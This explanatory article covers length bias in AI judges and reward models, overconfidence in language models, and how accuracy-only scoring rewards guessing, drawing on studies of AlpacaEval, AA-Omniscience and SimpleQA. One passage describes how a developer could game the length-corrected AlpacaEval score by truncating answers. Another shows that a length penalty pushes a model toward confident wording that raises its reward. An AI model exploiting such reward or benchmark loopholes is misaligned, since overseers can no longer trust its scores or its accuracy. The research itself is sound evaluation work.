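log-odds of a win = model effect + φ × tanh(length difference / standard deviation) + instruction effect

The model effect measures how good the tested model's answers are compared with the baseline's. The instruction effect accounts for some tasks suiting the baseline better than others. The coefficient φ measures how strongly the judge responds to length. The tanh function levels off, so a very large difference in length has little more effect than a fairly large one.

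After fitting the regression to the judge's choices, the researchers set the length difference to zero and recalculate the win rate. For example, if two models are equally good, φ is 0.8 and the tested model's answers are always one standard deviation longer, the length term is 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.61 and the uncorrected win rate is 65%. Without that term, the win rate is 50%.

The correction brought GPT-4 Turbo's win rates much closer together, to 41.9% when told to be concise and 51.6% when told to be detailed. It also brought AlpacaEval's ranking closer to that of Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on pairs of anonymous answers. The rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. Openly available preference-trained models lost the most places in the AlpacaEval ranking, which suggests that some of their earlier success came from length.

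A developer could still game the corrected score. Dubois and colleagues cut almost all of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only strong answers about as long as the baseline's. The regression then attributed the losses to the answers' short length, so the correction raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Restricting φ reduced it to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected figure.

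A more basic limitation is that the method compares models as if their answers had the same length, but sometimes the extra length is what makes an answer better, as with the warning about cold remedies. Agreement with Chatbot Arena doesn't rule out a remaining bias, because its voters may also favor longer answers.

### Removing length bias from reward models

Developers can apply a similar correction to the reward before using it to train a model. One approach estimates how scores rise with length and subtracts that trend. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which this raised the average score of 33 reward models by 3.11 points on RewardBench, a test of whether they pick the better answer. Such improvements can carry over to the language models trained with them. *RM-Bench* (2024) found that language models depended less on length for their win rates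 when their reward models more reliably chose a concise good answer over a wordy bad one.

The direction of the bias can also reverse. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. For each problem they obtained a correct solution, an incorrect one and a padded version of the correct one. The averages were 171, 184 and 477 words respectively. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one:

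| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Verbose correct solution | Verbose, after removing the length signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa couldn't tell correct solutions from incorrect ones of similar length, and it reached 83.7% accuracy only when the correct solution was much longer. The four newer models identified concise correct solutions far more reliably, but their accuracy fell by 8 to 25 points when the correct solution was padded. A lower score for padding is reasonable, but these models also ranked a wrong solution above the correct one more often when the correct one was long.

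Fein and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection, since the developers of the newer models chose training data to remove a preference for length. The evidence for overcorrection comes from mathematics, but on RewardBench2, which covers a much wider range of tasks, the newer models' scores still rose with length. The correlations were 0.27 to 0.47, compared with 0.61 for DeBERTa. Longer answers may be better more often on those tasks, so it is unclear how much of the relationship is bias.

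The last column of the table shows the effect of a correction inside the reward model. The researchers averaged the model's activations for verbose correct solutions, subtracted the average for concise ones, and scaled the result to get a direction p that represents verbosity. They then removed that direction from the activations h of every new answer before the model scored it:

corrected h = h − (p · h) p

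For the newer models, this recovered much of the accuracy lost to padding, except for Skywork-Llama-8B, where the gain was not statistically significant. Accuracy on concise solutions barely changed. DeBERTa's accuracy on verbose solutions fell to roughly chance, because removing the bias didn't give it the ability to judge mathematics.

Corrections for length bias that look successful across a whole dataset can fail on individual prompts. Fein and colleagues had each reward model choose the best of 64 answers to the same AlpacaEval prompt, and tested the method of subtracting a length trend from the rewards. With answers to all prompts pooled, the average strength of the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.32 to 0.04. Among answers to the same prompt, it rose from 0.10 to 0.12, and for several reward models it changed direction. The same-prompt correlation matters more in practice,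 because a reward model chooses between answers to one prompt. Their own method reduced that correlation to 0.04.

Even a correction that shortens answers may create a different problem. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters using a modern reward model, and subtracted a penalty for each token from the reward. At the strongest penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, but the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with free-form answers, fell from 56% to 41%, while its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Confidence and accuracy didn't change in runs without the penalty, so the penalty caused the shift.

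Lamparth and colleagues argue that training under a length penalty pushes a model toward other features that raise the reward, including confident wording. Their experiment used one small model, so it can't show how common the effect is. Few developers would notice it, because the usual tests of a length correction don't measure confidence. The researchers also reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference training, and none reported enough to show that a correction had removed one bias without strengthening another.

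## What counts as overconfidence and how much of it there is

A model can show confidence in four ways, and it may be overconfident in one but not in another. The first is internal confidence, the probability of being right that researchers can estimate from the model's output probabilities, repeated samples or activations. The second is a number stated in the text, such as "90% sure". The third is wording, since "probably 1871" commits the model to less than "1871" does. The fourth is the decision to answer at all, since a model can instead abstain by saying "I don't know" or asking for a missing detail.

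Suppose someone asks when a little-known bridge opened. The model gives 14 March 1871 a probability of 35% and spreads the other 65% over dozens of dates, none above 3%. Greedy decoding always picks 14 March, and sampling picks it about one time in three. Whichever method picks it, the model may well write "The bridge opened on 14 March 1871," just as it would if the probability were 99%. If sampling picks a date with a probability of 2%, the sentence is equally unhedged.

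Even if the model's internal confidence is perfectly calibrated, the reader gets a plain statement of fact that has a 65% chance of being wrong. If the reader then asks how sure the model is, it could write 90%, because nothing in decoding forces the stated number to match the internal confidence of 35%. The overconfidence is in the stated number, the wording and the decision to answer, not in the probabilities.

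### Comparing internal and stated confidence

Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, measured several kinds of confidence on the same questions. They tested 23 openly available models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each of seven languages. For each question they recorded the probability the model gave its chosen option, how many of ten repeated runs agreed, and the confidence the model stated, both as a percentage and as a phrase.

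The researchers turned phrases into numbers by asking people to mark the lowest and highest confidence that each phrase conveyed. For English phrases, the average range ran from 39% to 61%. A hedge therefore conveys a range of probabilities, and readers disagree about where that range lies.

The option probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by agreement between runs, wording, and finally stated percentages. The stated percentages clustered on multiples of five, and some were below 25%, the accuracy expected from guessing among four options. When the model also had to put its confidence into words, the average ECE of the option probabilities worsened from 0.11 with a plain prompt to 0.28.

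The ranking changed when the researchers removed the answer options and let a few of the models reply freely. ECE was then 0.54 for average token probability and 0.49 for wording, both very poor. Token probabilities in free text partly measure how predictable the phrasing is. In the bridge example, the model might split its probability between "14 March 1871" and "March 14, 1871", which are the same answer. None of these models was near the frontier, and calibration improved with size.

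A model can also misjudge its performance on a whole task. *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* (Bittel) describes a 2025 study that asked people and four chatbots to predict their scores, do the task, and then estimate how they had done. People typically lowered their estimates afterwards, though not far enough, while the chatbots tended to raise theirs. In a task based on identifying drawings, Google's Gemini predicted about 10 correct out of 20, got 0.93 on average, and then estimated that it had got 14.4. The chatbots in the study are now well out of date.

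### How often wrong answers carry a hedge

Most users never ask for a percentage, so the wording is usually the only sign of doubt they see. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) measured how often models hedge without being asked. They put 142 factual questions, each in two forms, to five open-weight models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b. One form was complete, such as a question about which tribe Geronimo led. The other left out the subject ("Of which tribe was this chief?") but kept the same correct answer.

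The models asked for clarification or declined on 34% of the incomplete questions and answered the rest. When they answered, they were wrong 39% of the time on the complete form and 52% of the time on the incomplete one. They named the subject they had assumed or pointed out that something was missing in only 27 of their 471 answers to incomplete questions.

Two raters coded each answer's wording as hedged ("I think", "might"), qualified or assertive ("definitely"). Of the wrong answers, 75.3% contained no hedge. The share ranged from 61% for Gemma 4 31B to 83% for Nemotron 3 Super. Wrong answers were hedged slightly more often when the question was incomplete (27%) than when it was complete (22%), but the difference could be due to chance.

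Hedges did carry some information. They appeared in 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones, and a hedged answer was wrong 64% of the time, compared with 40% for an unhedged one. But hedges were too rare to separate right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure of separation is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has more cautious wording than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. For a simple split into hedged and unhedged answers,

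AUROC = 0.5 + (0.247 − 0.111) / 2 = 0.57

Sadi and colleagues got 0.56 using all three levels of wording. A reader who relied on the wording to identify the wrong answer in such a pair would do little better than chance.

Some answers counted as unhedged in the 75.3% figure did contain a weak signal of doubt, because the "qualified" category covers words such as "likely" and "generally" as well as plain statements. Fourteen questions referred to answer options that the models never saw. The system prompt also told the models to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have discouraged hedging. The study had no condition without that instruction, so it can't show how much difference brevity made.

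### Answering or abstaining on AA-Omniscience

A model's decision to answer is easier to score than its wording, because the grader only needs to check whether the model answered and whether the answer was right. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of this decision. The original version has 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, from law and medicine to software, each with one short, exact answer. Models answer without search or other tools. They are told in the prompt to answer only if they are confident, and that abstaining is better than being wrong.

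Another AI model sorts the answers into four classes. For example, one question asks for the heating value of a type of coal coke to one decimal place, and the correct answer is 24.8. "25" counts as partly correct, "28.0" as incorrect, and a reply that the model isn't certain counts as not attempted. From these classes come three figures:

accuracy = correct / all questions

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

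net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

A correct answer scores one point, a wrong answer loses one, and an abstention scores zero. A model with probability p of being right gains p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, points on average by answering, so answering raises its expected score only when p is above 50%. The model in the bridge example has a 35% probability on its best date, so it would lose 0.3 points on average by answering. Tests that score only accuracy don't penalize wrong answers more than abstentions, so they reward guessing.

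In December 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67. The net score is accuracy minus the share of wrong answers, so about 12% of its answers were wrong. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the 21% of questions it didn't answer fully correctly, which is about 12/21, or 57%. Because the published scores are whole numbers, the true rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest accuracy in November, behind Fable 5.2, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

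The next table compares this result with those of four models from the first round of testing in November 2025. Their figures come from Jackson and colleagues and from the launch announcement, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), with missing values calculated from the formulas.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (v1.1) | 79% | 12% | 57% | 67 |
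| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 48% | 5 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 64% | 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 26% | −6 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 81% | −10 |

Accuracy alone doesn't show how often a model guesses. Grok 4 and GPT-5 both got 39% of questions right, but GPT-5 gave wrong answers to about ten more questions in every hundred. A model can also have a low hallucination rate and still know little. Claude 4.5 Haiku had by far the lowest rate in the table, yet about 58% of the answers it gave were wrong, compared with 13% for Fable 5.2, leaving aside partly correct replies.

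Very small models can therefore have low hallucination rates. In the current version, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 4%, and LFM3-1.7B, which has 1.7 billion parameters, had 8%. Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 1% on the earlier version in September 2026 for MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. A model that always abstained would have a rate of zero. A model with a rate of 8% gives more right answers than wrong ones only if its accuracy is above about 7.4%.

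The hallucination rate also doesn't measure calibration directly. Suppose a model answers 90 questions with 90% confidence, gets 81 right and 9 wrong, and declines ten more on which it would only be guessing. It is perfectly calibrated on the questions it answers, and the scoring favors answering all of them. Yet its hallucination rate is 47%, because it gave wrong answers to 9 of the 19 questions it didn't answer correctly. Fable 5.2's 57% rate may likewise include many errors where the model had good reason to answer and happened to be wrong.

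The best net score has risen since the first round of testing, from 4.8 in November 2025 to 44 in September 2026. Version 1.1 then removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so Fable 5.2's score of 67 probably understates the progress since September. Much of the gain came from answering more questions correctly. On the earlier version, Claude Fable 5.1 had 67% accuracy and a net score of 43, which implies that it gave wrong answers to 24% of the questions and had a hallucination rate of about 73%.

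### One model with three hallucination rates

The hallucination rates OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, are far lower than most of these. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) tracks changes in the company's figures using archived copies of its launch announcement. Early on the afternoon of September 3, OpenAI gave the model's rate as 4.2%. By 5:20 p.m. the figure was 2%, and by the following evening it was 4.2% again. The rate for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back.

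OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the model version, the software around it and the run. It said the changes were fixes meant to give its best estimate of the available model's performance. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads evaluation research at Snorkel AI, was not surprised by late updates but wanted companies to explain what had changed. A few points matter a lot when the rates are this low. Astra's rate is about a third of Sol's in the first figures and about a fifth in the revised ones.

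Readers can't check which figures are better. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that OpenAI's technical documentation contained "barely any details about the evaluation", not even the number of test items. The change from 4.2% to 2% would be about two answers on a 100-item test and 220 on a 10,000-item test.

Less than a week after the launch, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra and 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol on AA-Omniscience. Part of the gap between 4.2% and 51% may come from the denominator. For instance, Fable 5.2 gave wrong answers to 12% of all questions, 13% of the questions it answered and 57% of those it didn't get right, and any of the three could be called a "hallucination rate". AA-Omniscience also uses questions chosen for their difficulty and allows no search. Without a description of OpenAI's test, nobody outside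 the company can tell how much each difference contributes. Astra hallucinates less than Sol in both sets of figures, but neither set shows how often a user will meet a false answer in ordinary work.

### Confident answers when information is missing

Guessing is riskier on medical questions, and the right response is often to say that information is missing. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) took 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams and replaced the correct option in each with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer", so any other choice was wrong. They also asked the model for a confidence score and counted an error as unsafe if that score was above 80%.

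| Model | Chose "insufficient information" | Wrong | Average stated confidence | Unsafe errors, share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 61.8% | 86% | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36.8% | 63.2% | 87% | 42.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.8% | 76.2% | nearly 100% | 76.0% |
| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 80.8% | 69% | 18.6% |

The researchers also tested Llama 3 8B, but its published figures can't all be right, because they show more unsafe errors than errors.

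GPT-5 abstained half as often as GPT-4o but made fewer than half as many unsafe errors. It stated a confidence above 80% in about 23% of its wrong answers, compared with 69% for GPT-4o. GPT-5 was the most overconfident model in the table when judged by its decisions to answer, but the least overconfident when judged by its stated confidence.

The gap between stated and internal confidence also varied between models. Mistral 7B's stated confidence averaged nearly 100%, while its output probabilities gave the chosen option 66% on average. GPT-4o's two figures were close, at 86% and 88%, but both were far too high for medical questions whose remaining options were all wrong.

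GPT-5's result is more striking because its confidence was well calibrated on the unaltered questions, where it got 83% right and its stated confidence averaged 81%. A model can therefore be well calibrated on ordinary exam questions and still fail badly when the correct answer is removed from the options. The replacement option may have worsened the result, though. Removing the answer doesn't remove any facts about the patient, so a model that could work out the missing answer might reasonably hesitate to choose "insufficient information".

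In a separate experiment, Tahermazandarani and colleagues added warnings that clinical details might be missing, without changing the questions or options. Even the strongest warning lowered GPT-4o's average confidence only from 91% to 90%. They interpret this as a failure to respond to uncertainty. But the warning removed no information and accuracy barely changed, so a calibrated model would have had little reason to lower its confidence. The experiment with the missing answers is better evidence of overconfidence.

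More recent models also give definite answers when important details are missing, although the measured rate depends on the grader. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 health conversations. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash then replied. A reply passed if it acknowledged the missing information, qualified its advice or asked a question.

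Human and AI graders marked a sample of 50 replies without knowing which model had written each one. The four AI graders each passed between 66% and 84% of the replies, while the two independent clinicians passed 70% and 52%. The AI graders also tended to favor models from their own company, enough to change which model appeared safest.

Some of the deletions had not removed anything important. Of the 33 different prompts behind the sample, 14 could still be answered, and some only asked for a text to be rewritten. Afrasyab, a physician, therefore picked out 28 replies to clinical questions that lacked relevant information. The AI judges passed 79% of these on average, while the two clinicians passed 68% and 46%. By the clinicians' standards, between a third and a half of the replies were too definite. That range is rough because the sample is small and the clinicians disagreed.

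### Everyday questions in the United Kingdom

The tests so far use exam questions, deliberately hard facts or messages with parts cut out. In 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact began testing leading chatbots on questions that ordinary people might ask, including some about voter ID and support for asylum seekers. For its first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff asked the chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. They marked the repeated answers to 22 questions by hand for factual accuracy, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Transparency included whether a chatbot expressed uncertainty and acknowledged its limits.

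Full Fact found that many answers were accurate and reliable, and that no chatbot repeated the central piece of misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. It found clear failures of consistency in only a handful of cases. Asking the same question every day can reveal uncertainty that a single answer doesn't show. In the bridge example, asking every day for a week would probably produce several different dates, each stated as fact. But a live chatbot's answers may also change because of new search results or an update to the model.

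Chatbots repeatedly claimed too much in two ways. They sometimes presented outdated information as current, or missed a change in a policy or figure. Several also gave one answer for the whole United Kingdom when the rules differed between its four nations. A UK-wide answer can be true for most people who ask and still be overconfident, because it is presented as applying to everyone.

A missing qualification of this kind often takes only a few words to add. For example, patients in England generally pay for prescriptions, while those in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland get them free. A chatbot that says patients must pay would be right if it added "in England". A general reminder that rules may vary would take more words and would not tell a reader in Wales whether to expect a charge.

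## Why guessing pays: next-word prediction and accuracy scoring

A model that gives an exact opening date for a little-known bridge instead of saying "I don't know" is guessing. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue that two stages of development encourage such guesses. Pretraining produces a model that makes up details it had no way to learn, even if every sentence in the training data is true. Later training could teach the model to abstain, but developers compare models mainly by accuracy, which gives no credit for abstaining. Three of the four authors have worked at OpenAI.

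### Why generating text is harder than judging it

The argument starts by comparing the task of writing a text with the task of labeling a given text as valid or an error. In the labeling task, half of the texts are valid and come from the same source as the training data, and the other half are errors picked at random from all plausible errors.

Any language model can do the labeling, because it gives every text a probability. If there are |E| possible errors, the rule is to label a text valid when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and an error otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model that labels badly by this rule must also write many errors. Roughly, its error rate in writing is at least twice its error rate in labeling:

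err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V| / |E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model writes an error, err_iiv is the share of texts it mislabels ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), and |V| is the number of valid texts. The term |V| / |E| is small when erroneous texts far outnumber valid ones. The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probabilities that the model and the source of its training data give to the texts above the threshold.

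Suppose a model has no idea when someone was born and gives each of 365 dates the same probability, 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so the rule labels every date an error, including the correct one. The model therefore mislabels all the valid texts and none of the errors, and err_iiv is ½. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The formula gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, and the model's true error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

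The proof has separate cases for texts above and below the threshold. An error above the threshold has a probability of more than 1/|E| under the model but makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the labeling test, so it adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv. Below the threshold, the mislabeled texts are the valid ones. If δ is small, the model must give texts below the threshold about as much total probability as the source does. Valid texts can receive little of this probability, because there are few of them and each gets at most 1/|E|, so most of it goes to errors.

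Pretraining tends to make δ small for the same reason it tends to leave a model calibrated. If δ were not zero, rescaling the probabilities above the threshold would reduce the training penalty. But δ concerns how often texts occur, not how confident the model is in an answer. A model that always wrote "I don't know" would make no errors, but its δ would be large because most of the training data contain answers.

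The theorem therefore doesn't make hallucination inevitable. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the argument, gives the counterexample of a program that answers from a database and a calculator and abstains on everything else. Such a program would never hallucinate. But a model can't match its training data in the theorem's sense and also avoid errors on facts that it can't tell from falsehoods. To stop guessing, it has to abstain more often than abstentions appear in the data.

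Some of these errors arise because a model is badly suited to a task. In the 1980s and 1990s, many language models predicted each word from only the two words before it. Such a model must complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" the same way, because both end in "out of". If half the prompts begin with "She" and half with "He", it will get at least half of them wrong. Counting letters is a modern example, since it is awkward for a model that processes text as tokens. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while the reasoning model R1 spelled the word out and reliably counted one.

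### Facts missing from the training data

A better model doesn't help with facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Suppose the training data mention birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those are the only mention of a person's birthday. A method that goes back to Alan Turing then estimates about a 20% chance that the next mention will be of someone new. Intuitively, if many people appear only once, many others were probably left out by chance.

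If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, and users ask about people in the same proportions as that data, about 20% of their questions will concern birthdays the model has never seen. A guess at one of these has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so Kalai and colleagues conclude that a model pretrained on that data should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts.

The proof in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* uses the number of facts a model has seen only once to estimate how often it will face a fact it has never seen. The facts seen once need not be the ones the model gets wrong, because in the proof a model can memorize every fact it has seen.

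The full theorem holds with a probability of at least 99%:

err ≥ sr − 2 / |E| − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, sr is the share of them whose question is answered only once in the data, and |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. For birthdays, the second term is about half a percentage point. The third depends heavily on N. With sr at 20% and δ at zero, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 18% for 100 million examples and 8% for a million. For the 1,000 mentions in the example, the theorem guarantees no minimum.

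The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- Every training example is true, though some may be abstentions.
- Each question has one correct answer, which can be written in only one way.
- The correct answers are random and independent, so knowing one doesn't help with another.
- Test questions come up in the same proportions as questions in the training data.

Real data don't match these assumptions. False statements in the data, or several ways of writing the same fact, would probably add errors, while clues to an answer elsewhere in the data would reduce them. Kalai and colleagues cite experiments by Miao and Kearns that largely support the predicted link between hallucination, calibration and facts that appear only once.

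The theorem doesn't explain why models have so often invented book and article references. Most publications are listed many times, on authors' web pages, in CVs and in other works' references, so few should appear only once in the training data. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause is a poor model, since neural networks store titles less reliably than databases do.

Pretraining alone also cannot explain how finished assistants behave. In 2025 the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The model had received further training after pretraining, and the prompt gave it an easy way to abstain.

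### Why accuracy scoring rewards a guess

Accuracy scoring gives one point for a correct answer and none for anything else. A model with probability p of being right scores p points on average by answering and zero by abstaining, so guessing is better whenever an answer has any chance of being right, even 1 in 365. Giving the model a search engine doesn't remove this incentive, because guessing still has the higher expected score when the search fails. Accuracy scoring also rewards false precision. When a question asks for a date, "September 30" might earn a point, but "sometime in autumn" can't, even if it is true.

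Taking away points for errors changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs L points, answering is worth more than abstaining when

p − (1 − p) × L > 0, or p > L / (1 + L)

The table applies this to the bridge example, where the best guess at the date has a 35% chance of being right, and to an answer with an 80% chance.

| Penalty L | Answer only above | Average score at 35% | Average score at 80% |
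|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.35 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.30 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 75% | −1.60 | 0.20 |
| 9 | 90% | −5.50 | −1.00 |

When the penalty L is 0, the score is accuracy, and when L is 1, it is the net score AA-Omniscience uses. The right penalty depends on how much harm an error would do. For example, making up the meaning of an acronym usually does less harm than making up the weight limit of an elevator.

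An examiner can create the same incentive by rewarding abstention. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one earns 0 and an abstention earns t, answering has the higher expected score when p, the probability of being correct, is above t. Giving 0.75 points for abstaining therefore sets the same threshold as deducting 3 points for an error and giving 0 for abstaining.

Few influential tests do either. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, in which an AI grader scores replies to real users' requests out of 10. Even there, "I don't know" might get only 3 or 4 points because it is unhelpful, while a fair answer containing hallucinations could get 5 or 6.

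Developers often report only accuracy, even on benchmarks that distinguish errors from abstentions, such as SimpleQA. This set of short factual questions grades each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, wanted models to answer as many questions correctly as possible and skip those they weren't confident about.

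Kalai and colleagues showed how much this choice matters by giving two small OpenAI models the SimpleQA questions, first without a scoring rule and then with an instruction to always make their best guess.

| Model | Instruction | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | None | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | Always guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
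| GPT-5-mini | Always guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

Without an instruction to guess, o4-mini had the higher accuracy, but it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. A penalty of just 0.1 points per error would have put GPT-5-mini ahead. When both models were guessing, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate, so o4-mini's lead came from guessing more often. The instruction turned nearly all of GPT-5-mini's abstentions into answers, but only about one in eleven of these was right, so it had evidently been abstaining mostly on questions it would have gotten wrong.

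The least certain step in the argument is how strongly these scores shape finished models. Kalai and colleagues show that accuracy rewards guessing, but they don't measure how much developers give up to get a higher score. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it was less accurate on SimpleQA than the older o4-mini. OpenAI's public summary of the research, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), presents a similar comparison as an example of accuracy being misleading.

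Training can also reward guessing without a leaderboard. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) point out in *Honesty over Accuracy* that under the usual rewards for checkable answers, a guess never does worse than an abstention. During training, this score directly changes the model's parameters.

### An experiment with a consistency check

If scoring by accuracy discourages abstention, a method that reduces hallucinations may appear to make a model worse. Kalai and colleagues tested this on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Their method had each model answer every question twice and then judge whether its two answers agreed. The system returned the first answer if they agreed and "I don't know" if they didn't.

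In the bridge example, the most likely date has a probability of 35% and no other date has more than 3%. Two random samples would therefore give different dates at least 85% of the time, and the system would usually abstain. It wouldn't catch an error that the model made in every sample.

The table shows the results when the questions mentioned no scoring rule. The penalized score takes off one point for each wrong answer.

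| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with check | Penalized score | Penalized score with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy and raised every penalized score. For GPT-5, wrong answers fell from 44% of questions to 14% (calculated as accuracy minus the penalized score), while correct answers fell from 49% to 42%. The check removed about four wrong answers for every correct one, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would still reject it.

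The OpenAI model in this experiment may have been GPT-5.2 rather than GPT-5. *Reproducing the experiments for the paper "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations"*, a copy of the notes that accompany the code, lists GPT-5.2 with the same total cost for the experiment. The comparison with and without the check is valid for either model.

### Stating the penalty in the question

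Hiding the penalty for errors is also a problem, because the best policy depends on the penalty's size. A model that answers only when it is 90% sure does well if each error loses nine points, but badly if errors lose nothing. Kalai and colleagues propose an "open rubric", which states the scoring rule in the question. For example, the rule might give 0.75 points for abstaining, so the model should abstain if its chance of being right is below 75%. A model that follows such instructions can guess on one test and abstain on another, so it no longer has to give up accuracy to be cautious.

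Some exams for people have long deducted points for wrong answers and said so in their instructions, including earlier versions of the American SAT and several of India's national entrance exams. Kalai and colleagues want developers to add open rubrics like these to the benchmarks they already use, because specialized hallucination tests seldom appear on the main leaderboards.

They repeated their experiment with open rubrics for penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. The two-answer method now improved the scores of all four models at every penalty. For example, GPT-5's score rose from 0.18 to 0.30 with a penalty of 1, and its accuracy rose from 0.50 to 0.51 with no penalty.

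The gain in accuracy came from a different method, used when there was no penalty. Abstaining is pointless without a penalty, so the model picked the better of its two answers instead of checking whether they agreed. The result shows that a system given the scoring rule can use two answers to gain accuracy on one test and to abstain on another. Checking for agreement still lowers accuracy.

Stating the rule also helped without the two-answer method. With a penalty of 1, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 in the closed version to 0.18 in the open one, and Grok 4's rose from 0.02 to 0.22. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 0.37 to 0.46 when it was told to guess. With one exception, the models abstained more whenever the stated threshold rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question.

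### Whether models act on a stated penalty

Other experiments have found even less response. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told ten models that a correct answer earned one point, abstaining earned zero, and an error carried a penalty, which they varied up to 100 points. They also asked the models to state their confidence as a number. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions from many fields), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and GSM8K.

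With a penalty of 100 for a wrong answer, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. The models still answered almost everything, and their stated confidence hardly changed. Explicitly telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to abstain made almost no difference.

The researchers then applied the threshold themselves, counting an answer as an abstention if the model's stated confidence was too low to justify answering at that penalty. This improved every model's score. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini's average rose from −0.54 to −0.09, on a scale that divides each score by one plus the penalty. Wang and colleagues conclude that models often have useful information about their own uncertainty but don't act on it.

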